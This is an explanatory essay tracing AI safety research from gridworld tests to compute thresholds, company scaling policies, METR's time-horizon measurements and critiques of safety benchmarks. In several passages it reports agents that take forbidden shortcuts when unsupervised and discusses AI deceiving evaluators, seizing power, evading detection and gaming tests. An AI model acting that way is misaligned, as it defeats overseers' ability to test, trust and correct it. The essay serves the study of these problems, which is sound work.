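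Some of the tests stayed closer to the early concern. Bostrom had warned of a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong. In one gridworld, an agent that takes a forbidden shortcut loses 30 points if a supervisor is present and nothing if the supervisor is away. Both programs tested learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away.

Leike and colleagues left out other problems, including scalable oversight, interpretability (understanding how a system reaches its decisions) and interactions between several agents. They found these problems harder to specify as gridworlds, but did not consider them unimportant. The cancer researchers Fujimura studied chose "do-able" problems in much the same way.

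*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a more complex simulated world than earlier tests had used. Standard agents did their tasks well in it but caused large side effects. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), used the same world to study a worry about the fate of humanity, measuring side effects by how much an agent disturbed patterns of green cells.

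That work also led back towards the original question. Turner and colleagues had proposed penalising an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, so it discourages the agent from acquiring power that its task does not require. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reused the box test with agents that receive a written description of the grid, and added similar tests set in realistic work such as moving a database.

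### Why researchers preferred testable problems

Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of superintelligence could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and noted that critics had already complained of this. They wanted problems that were ready for experiments and relevant to the systems their colleagues were building. Such problems would give researchers results to learn from and make the subject respectable to people who did not expect superintelligence soon. Leike and colleagues added that standard image datasets had greatly accelerated computer vision research, and that AI safety had nothing comparable.

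Christiano had different reasons for working on prosaic AI. He thought researchers could study it almost as well in 2016 as they could once it existed, because most of the missing technical details would not change the basic problem. He also thought safety research would matter most if powerful AI arrived soon, in which case developers would probably have built it with familiar methods.

Five years later, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) revised the list in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, naming four problems "ready for research": making systems robust to attacks and rare events, monitoring them, aligning them with human values, and systemic safety, which concerns the setting in which people use them. As *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes, this was a broader idea of safety than that of Amodei and colleagues. But Hendrycks and colleagues chose technical examples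 of systemic safety, such as software that defends against cyberattacks and software that helps leaders forecast events, partly because they expected most of their readers to be technical researchers.

An appendix to the list rates twelve research problems from one to three for importance, neglect and tractability. Work got the top rating for importance if it would directly reduce the risk of the more plausible permanent catastrophes, so the original concern still guided the choice of problems. Detecting unusual inputs got top marks for importance and tractability. Unintended consequences, the category that includes side effects, got the lowest mark for tractability, despite the earlier gridworlds and formulas. This meant a large research effort was unlikely to achieve much yet, perhaps because the basic ideas were missing. Hendrycks and colleagues added that newcomers might be more useful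 on popular problems where they could start work at once.

Hendrycks and colleagues also saw how a testable version of a problem could replace the problem itself. Research on attacks against AI systems had concentrated on attackers who make only tiny changes to an input, such as an image. This made defences easy to compare, but real attackers have no such limit. Someone trying to get malicious software past a detector can change it as much as they like. Hendrycks and colleagues accepted that simplified problems help research progress, but advised against relying too heavily on any one of them.

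### Arguments over safety benchmarks

Advocates of safety benchmarks later argued that the field needed many more of them. Benchmarks would show which research was making progress and give researchers a professional reason to work on safety, including in China, where Western policy arguments might have little influence. Companies might compete for good scores, and auditors and regulators would have something to check besides a company's procedures.

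These advocates expected companies to produce too few good benchmarks, since a strict one could make their products look bad. They also recognised that benchmarks go out of date, and that a crude test of honesty might favour models that hid their dishonesty well. They recommended naming each benchmark after the specific property it measured, and avoiding names like SafeLife that suggested safety in general. Even so, they thought bad benchmarks were probably better than none, because critics would soon expose the faults. British public health history gives reason to doubt this, since Parliament wrote the crude death rate into law after statisticians had exposed its faults.

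Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, was more doubtful about testing. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay from his blog, contrasts AI with cars. Engineers can crash a test car and learn roughly what would happen in a real accident. Karnofsky gave four reasons why this might not work for AI:

- **The Lance Armstrong problem:** if researchers catch an AI system deceiving them less often, it may have become more honest or better at avoiding detection, as the cyclist was for years.
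- **The King Lear problem:** good behaviour while people are in charge does not show what a system would do if it could take power from them.
- **The lab mice problem:** early systems may be too limited to show the behaviour that researchers most need to study.
- **The first contact problem:** nobody has experience of anything far more capable than people.

Better tests can help with some of these problems. Since about 2024, researchers have been able to study deceptive behaviour in real models. This has eased the lab mice problem but made the Armstrong problem more urgent. The King Lear problem is harder, because a fully realistic test would have to give a system a real chance to take control. Leike and colleagues made the point more generally in 2017, writing that a set of tests can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none.

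### Did the systems change, or the questions?

A July 2026 database of the field's history lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including new organisations, publications, grants and laws. Foundations and strategy, the kind of work Bostrom and Yudkowsky did, fell from 67 per cent of events in 2005 to 2013 to 6 per cent in 2024 to 2026, while technical safety rose to about 60 per cent.

These percentages exaggerate the change. The 67 per cent in the first period is six of nine events, and the 6 per cent in the last is about five of 82, excluding grants. Recorded work on foundations and strategy stayed at about the same level while everything else grew. The data also cover recent years in much more detail. Every event before 2013 is the founding of an organisation, so the early share leaves out most of what those organisations wrote. There are other signs of decline, though. The Future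 of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, and that year MIRI moved from technical research to communications and policy.

The simplest explanation for the shift is that researchers gained real systems to study. In the early 2000s they had little to experiment on, so it made sense to begin with philosophy. Amodei and colleagues suggested that side effects and reward hacking had received little attention because simple agents in simple settings rarely show them. Hendrycks and colleagues added hidden abilities to their list after the language model GPT-3 proved able to do arithmetic it had not been explicitly taught. In the database, work on interpretability and on controlling untrustworthy AI first appears in 2020 and 2021, as large models were arriving. On this account, researchers were asking the same questions with better methods. Leike and colleagues said they had chosen even their gridworlds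 with "very powerful artificial agents" in mind.

This explanation fits the growth after 2020 better than the choices of 2016 and 2017. Researchers ran the first tests in small invented worlds rather than on systems in use, and left out problems that did not fit those worlds. The explanation also does not easily account for why reducing competition between developers was not one of Hendrycks and colleagues' four problems, since by 2021 that competition was as real as the models. They warned that it could lead companies to neglect safety, and gave this as a reason for technical research. They called policy work integral to safety but left it to a separate field, AI governance.

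## How numbers entered AI safety rules, 2022 to 2026

Hendrycks and colleagues left policy to the field of AI governance, which deals with laws, standards and company practices. Some of the field's first numerical limits applied to hardware. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that reached both of two thresholds, one for calculating speed and one for how fast a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the data rate cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The A800 calculated as fast as the A100 but was legal to sell. A year later the department dropped the data rate from the rule and set new limits on computing performance.

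Governments also wanted a number for AI models themselves, and they settled on the compute threshold. Legal or voluntary duties apply to a model if its training used more than a set amount of computation.

### Six operations per parameter

A language model consists mainly of parameters, numbers that its developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. The developer feeds in the text as short pieces called tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Hence

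training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

Many developers keep these figures secret, but outsiders can make a rougher estimate from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run.

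### The thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times that many. Developers of models above this threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it from theft. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may apply the same duties to a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026.

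The American figure is ten times higher. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Commerce Department proposed a regular reporting rule in 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. California has used the same 10²⁶ threshold since January 2026, requiring large developers of models above it to publish a safety policy and report serious incidents. New York has passed a similar law.

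The EU Act calls models above its threshold models "with systemic risk". It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant effect on the EU market, because the models are widely used or could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. "Systemic" here describes how far the harm from a model could reach. The early concern about AI was systemic in another sense too, because it covered how causes such as competition between developers would combine. Competition is not a property of any one model, so a list of models above a threshold cannot include it.

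The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, narrowed the subject again. It names four risks that every company signing its safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other risks, but those can differ from one company to the next.

### A filter that ages in both directions

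Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the fullest case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and so more likely to be dangerous. A developer can estimate the amount of computation before training starts, when there is no model to test. The calculation costs almost nothing and leaves little room for dispute, and outsiders can check it against records of chip use. Very large training runs are also expensive, so the duties apply to a few rich companies and not to universities. Heim and Koessler recommended the threshold only as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination. Tests of those models should then determine which safeguards they need.

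Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, replied in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between computation and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Small recent models often outperform large older ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, which was released the year before. By the formula above, training the Llama model took about a fifth as much computation.

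Better methods explain much of this. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, describes overall capability as "effective compute", the product of two quantities:

effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier

The multiplier stands for everything researchers learn about getting more out of each operation. If it triples every year, then after two years a developer could match today's 10²⁶ model with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and a few weeks later with fewer than 10²⁵, which is under the European threshold. As chips get cheaper and more companies can afford 10²⁵ operations, the threshold also covers more models that are no longer near the frontier. Raising it would exclude some of those models, but would also let developers match today's 10²⁶ model without crossing the threshold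 even sooner.

The figure for training computation also excludes computation used after training. A model can often answer harder questions if its user lets it work for longer, and a company can run many copies together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a guess by the forecaster Peter Wildeford that AI companies can use something like 10,000 times as much computation on their own models as members of the public can.

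Hooker's objections would defeat a rule that used the number of computing operations to measure danger, as carbon dioxide equivalence at least roughly measures warming. They are weaker against Heim and Koessler's filter, which can still work if some harmless models exceed the threshold. But the filter has to catch nearly all the dangerous models, and it misses more of them as efficiency rises.

### Tests that trigger safeguards

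Company safety policies are meant to provide closer scrutiny. In September 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the basic components of what it called responsible scaling policies. Anthropic adopted the first one that month. By February 2025, at least eight companies had published such policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Most of the policies follow the same steps. The company names an ability that would make serious harm possible, such as giving a person with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. It then tests whether a model has that ability, using what are called dangerous-capability evaluations. If the model has it, or comes close, the company must put specified safeguards, such as stronger protection against theft and filters that block dangerous requests, in place before going further. Anthropic's first policy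 also required new evaluations whenever effective compute had grown fourfold.

If a model failed tests of the component tasks, the company could be fairly sure that it could not do the whole job. A model that passed was harder to judge, because answering test questions about viruses is easier than making a virus. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had reached the capability threshold that required them, because it could no longer rule this out.

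A published figure may contribute little to such a decision, as a 2026 review shows. In its February risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development as very low, and cited a survey about the use of its models. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall level of risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

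### Progress in hours of human work

METR's best-known contribution is a single number for how capable AI models are. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then gives each model the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

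probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(*β* × log₂(*t* / *h*)))

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical model with a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 0.6 should complete 65 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of two-hour tasks and 35 per cent of four-hour tasks. Its horizon at an 80 per cent success rate is only about 24 minutes.

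In early 2025 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about 110 minutes, and this time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

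The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, though people often read it as how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. A horizon of a week also doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for a week. The people METR timed were new to each task, as a freelancer would be, while an employee already knows the project. Most of the original tasks also had clear instructions and an answer that a computer could check, and METR found that models did worse on messier work.

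The figures for the longest tasks are also the least certain. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes these capabilities as increasingly hard to measure.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts, for example, raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. The trend is therefore better evidence than any single model's score.

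The other reanalysis concerns construct validity, or whether a test measures what people say it measures. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for AI. Among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Equal steps on the chart therefore do not always represent equal progress. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

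METR has begun to test work that has no checkable answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from the November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results matter for forecasts about AI research because choosing what to study is closer to this kind of work than to debugging a program. But the results also depend on the opinions of METR's staff, which are harder for outsiders to check than whether a program runs.

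### Twice as fast

If AI systems did most of the work of improving AI, progress might become too fast for people to oversee. Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, therefore includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra summarises the threshold as having two conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" that capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI doing research, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

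In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. A fuller, private version was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated from one of its leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

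METR's staff had meanwhile spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They published their findings on 5 November. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the estimates below, which compare progress since October 2025 with the earlier rate.

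| Basis | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
| Statistical margin of error (95%) | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

All three ranges include the threshold of two, so the published figures don't show whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so a regulator who watched only compute would have missed the change.

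If overall progress doubles while computing power contributes the same amount, the contribution from better methods must more than double. For example, if each had contributed one unit of progress a year and the total rose from two units to four, better methods would have to contribute three. Cotra estimates that compute multipliers, which measure the gains from better methods, are growing about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. After allowing for the experiments that researchers also need, she estimates that AI may be making their labour about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times, but this only weakly supports her estimate because METR had warned in May that it is hard to get accurate answers from surveys of this kind.

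Most of METR's reasons are not public. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove material that could speed up other developers. The redacted evidence includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

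Mowshowitz thinks the index is only the part of the case that METR was allowed to publish, and that the unpublished part is stronger. If so, readers who focus on the 1.9 are studying the evidence that mattered less to the people who made the judgement.

In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, on 6 November 2026, Cotra, who had not seen the redacted material, concluded that the threshold had "already been crossed". Anthropic said in its amended S-1 securities filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

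There is a good argument for letting a company act on expectations, because if acceleration compounds, a warning delayed until there is proof may come too late. The amended filing gave a warning without relying on observations of current models. But outsiders can't check an expectation until later, and a company that would rather not meet a threshold can avoid it by predicting slower progress. In Porter's history, the Corps of Engineers accepted formulas because hostile outsiders could hold it to them. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote its own formula and kept the right to decide when it applied.

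### Evidence before verification

Six weeks before METR's assessment, Cotra (2026) had explained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* why this kind of arrangement could not support safety standards. Several companies had reported that AI systems had acted against their developers' wishes, and some industry leaders wanted to slow development. People were discussing how outside evaluators might verify promises to slow down, but Cotra thought this was the wrong place to start.

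A claim must be definite before anyone can verify it. A company might claim, for example, that a model will not try to escape human control, but researchers have no settled way to measure this, and good scores may mean only that the model learned in training to do well on the test. Cotra considers companies' present claims too general to confirm or refute. Industry-wide standards would first need a shared understanding of how large the risk is, what companies are doing about it and how well that works. She therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish far more evidence before anyone tries to certify safety.

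Readers would still have to trust that investigators were not lying. They would not have to trust the investigators' judgement on difficult scientific questions, because they could study the evidence and reach their own conclusions. Cotra expects three benefits:

- Companies could copy one another's safety methods, which they now find hard to do because rivals rarely share details in private.
- Scientists outside the companies could take part. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but have much less to gain from faster progress.
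- The public could judge the evaluators, so a company would gain less by choosing a friendly one.

Cotra wants to give distrustful outsiders the material behind a judgement, rather than a ratio to check as the Corps of Engineers did, and accepts that experts will interpret it differently. This suits AI safety, where nobody yet knows what the right number would be, but readers have to do much more work to assess the material than to check a ratio.

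METR's November assessment fell well short of her standard, although she works there. She had allowed for some redaction to protect trade secrets, but in Anthropic's case the redactions covered most of the important evidence. Anthropic's reason went beyond ordinary secrecy, because details of how a company doubled its rate of progress could help its rivals do the same, and people who fear fast progress have cause to want those details kept private. Publishing evidence about how well a safety method works is less likely to carry that risk. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give elected officials the full report. Outside scientists would learn nothing more unless Congress published it.

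### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that the public should decide how much risk to accept, and that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over that decision. The paper is mainly about military AI, but its argument also applies to company policies.

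Khlaaf and Myers West contrast AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped found the formal analysis of technological risk during the Cold War. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in daily life. He thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate the risks and society's representatives should decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West find no such division of labour in AI. They also reject average human performance as a standard of safety, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. A time horizon of a week, for instance, does not measure what happens when the model gets the task wrong.

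Nuclear engineers could estimate how often a pump or valve would fail, and so express a reactor's risk in deaths per year. Nobody has comparable data on how often an AI system might escape human control, which weakens the comparison with nuclear power. A legislature that set a limit in deaths could not tell whether a company had met it. Khlaaf and Myers West also regard such existential risks as speculative, and accuse safety organisations of using them to justify looser standards for military AI. That charge fits some arguments about an arms race with China better than it fits METR, which mostly warned in its 2026 publications that companies' evidence was inadequate or their monitoring flawed.

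Their argument about who makes the decision is stronger. METR helped devise the company policies and now reviews how Anthropic applies its own. Anthropic chose a doubling as its threshold, and no legislature voted on it. Elected governments chose the thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, but those determine only which developers have duties. Under the EU's code of practice, each company that signs the safety chapter sets its own criteria for whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Publishing the evidence, as Cotra proposes, would let many more people estimate that risk, but the companies would still decide how much everyone else has to accept.

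## What AI safety benchmarks measure and how they fail as targets

Company safety policies depend on test results, and good results are reassuring only if the tests measure safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measure a model's general capability. If so, a developer could train a larger model, see its safety scores rise along with its other scores, and announce progress on safety. They called this safetywashing. Dan Hendrycks, who had led the work on the 2021 list of safety problems, was a co-author.

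### One score for general capability

Ren and colleagues first needed a measure of capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled them so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then gave each benchmark a weight:

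capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Here *z* is a model's rescaled score on a benchmark and *w* is that benchmark's weight. The method picks the weights that best separate the models. This single score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the results, because models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two orders are the same, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other. They treated anything below 40 per cent as low. For comparison, maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5 per cent.

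| What the benchmark aims to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safeguards | Three sets of attacks | −28.4% to −42.8% |
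| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks examined in "Safetywashing" were closely correlated with capability. On others, more capable models did no better, and on sycophancy they did worse. WMDP tests weapons-related knowledge, and a model counts as safer when it gets fewer answers right. Its scores track capability about as closely as ETHICS scores do, but in the opposite direction, so a developer can't just build a smarter model and present the resulting WMDP score as safety progress.

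How closely a safety benchmark tracks accuracy can depend on the scoring formula. A well-calibrated model is right 70 per cent of the time when it reports 70 per cent confidence. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the reported confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. A weak model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always reports 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A stronger model that is right 90 per cent of the time but always reports complete certainty is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of 0.9 × 0² + 0.1 × 1² = 0.10. Across chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5 per cent for the Brier score and 20.1 per cent for a measure of calibration error alone.

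A test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. A model that knows more may repeat fewer falsehoods, which benefits its users. Ren and colleagues mainly wanted safety researchers to work on problems that don't shrink as models become more capable. They also proposed defining AI safety research as a set of goals that measurement can separate from general capability. That definition would narrow the field again, because nobody can calculate a correlation for a concern that has no benchmark. For this reason, their own study left out research on how models reach their decisions.

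### Tests that share a name

A later paper, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), audited safety benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between capability and misalignment was −0.45 among the first 21 models but only −0.16 among 40. Models with similar capability scores also differed in safety depending on which company had made them. The benchmarks therefore seem to measure something that developers can influence separately from capability. But on one jailbreak test, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the test could not be used to compare those 11.

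Even a test that doesn't measure capability may fail to measure safety. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the benchmarks by concept, such as bias or refusal, and checked whether tests of the same concept ranked the models similarly. For safety concepts the agreement was often weak, so a company could look good or bad on "bias" depending on which test it chose. Sometimes tests with the same format agreed more closely than tests of the same concept.

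Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions that tests for bias, were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases.

Weak agreement doesn't show which test is wrong, or that any of them is. Bias takes several forms, and two good tests might measure different ones. In that case the fault lies in giving them the same name. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, found that loose concepts are common. Their 29 reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 for construct validity. They found that:

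- 78.2 per cent of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is one contested term.
- Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks.
- 16.0 per cent used estimates of uncertainty or statistical tests to compare models.
- 53.4 per cent offered evidence that the test was valid.

Only about 41 per cent of the benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition of what they measured. The lack of statistics matters too, because on a test with 500 tasks, a model that solves 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a rival two points ahead may not be any better. Designers also often reuse convenient material. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score on it doesn't predict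 how a model will handle larger numbers. Alignment benchmarks made up only 8.1 per cent of the sample, so these figures describe language-model testing in general more than safety testing.

### Known risks and known triggers

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and sorted them by how much their designers already knew about the risk.

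| What the benchmark looks for | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known risks, using known triggers | 170 | A fixed list of jailbreak prompts |
| New forms of known risks | 33 | An automated search for new jailbreaks |
| Documented risks that safety tests usually neglect | 5 | Situations unlike the training data |
| Unforeseen risks | 2 | Unexpected behaviour when agents interact |

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed distributional shift, in which a system faces situations unlike its training data, as one of five problems. Other researchers study it as a reliability problem, but safety benchmarks have largely neglected it.

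As Leike and colleagues warned in 2017, passing a set of tests does not prove that a model is safe, yet only 34 per cent of the 210 benchmarks list the risks they leave out. Most also measure the risks they do cover crudely. Yu and colleagues found that 79 per cent rely mainly or entirely on a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms.

They suggest one improvement, which is to combine a model's refusal rate with how often people actually make that kind of request:

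exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The table applies this to Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model. The prevalence figures come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Unrefused requests per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
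| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

For sexual content, for example, 0.194 × 0.0593 is about 0.0115, or 1,150 in 100,000. (One table in the paper swaps the refusal rates and results for the last two rows, so these figures use the rates in the paper's appendix, which fit the formula.) The refusal rates all look fairly high, but the model would answer about a thousand times as many requests for sexual content as requests about self-harm.

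Exposure shows what users will encounter better than the refusal rate does, but it would be a dangerous target. If Claude 3 Haiku refused one more percentage point of the requests for sexual content, it would answer 59 fewer per 100,000 queries. Refusing every request about self-harm would prevent only 1.1 answers per 100,000 queries. A developer trying to reduce total exposure would therefore ignore self-harm, even though a single bad answer there might lead to a death.

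Yu and colleagues add severity to the calculation for this reason. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers in 12.5 per cent of one set of suicide-related scenarios. The estimated potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. This estimate is useful to a health ministry, but it measures a product's popularity as well as the model's behaviour.

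For copyright, they could express severity in dollars. They considered a service with 3.65 million queries a year and assumed that 1 per cent were attempts to get round the safeguards, 0.6 per cent of those attempts succeeded, 0.2 per cent of the successes led to a lawsuit, and a typical award was $31,591. Multiplying these gives an expected cost of about $14,000 a year. The calculation is rough because each factor is uncertain, and the 1 per cent covers attempts of every kind, not just those involving copyright.

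### Learning the test

SWE-bench Verified lost its value once developers competed on it, as Goodhart's law would predict. Models have to fix faults in real open-source software, and hidden tests check each fix. OpenAI created the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older one and kept 500. Scores on it became standard in announcements of new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting them that February.

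GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions, so their training data included at least some of the material. In one problem, the hidden tests required a setting to have a specific name, which the instructions didn't give. GPT-5.2 reproduced the name from information it had learned about a later version of the software.

The problems could have entered the training data without any developer cheating, because they come from public websites that companies train on. Bean and colleagues point out that a popular test can also lose value without a leak. Developers keep the training methods that raise their score, and over time these methods may suit the test better than the work it represents.

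The benchmark had other faults. Engineers audited 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Many of the hidden tests rejected correct solutions. With about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems flawed, a model with no inside knowledge would be unlikely to score much above 84 per cent, and the best score was already 80.9 per cent.

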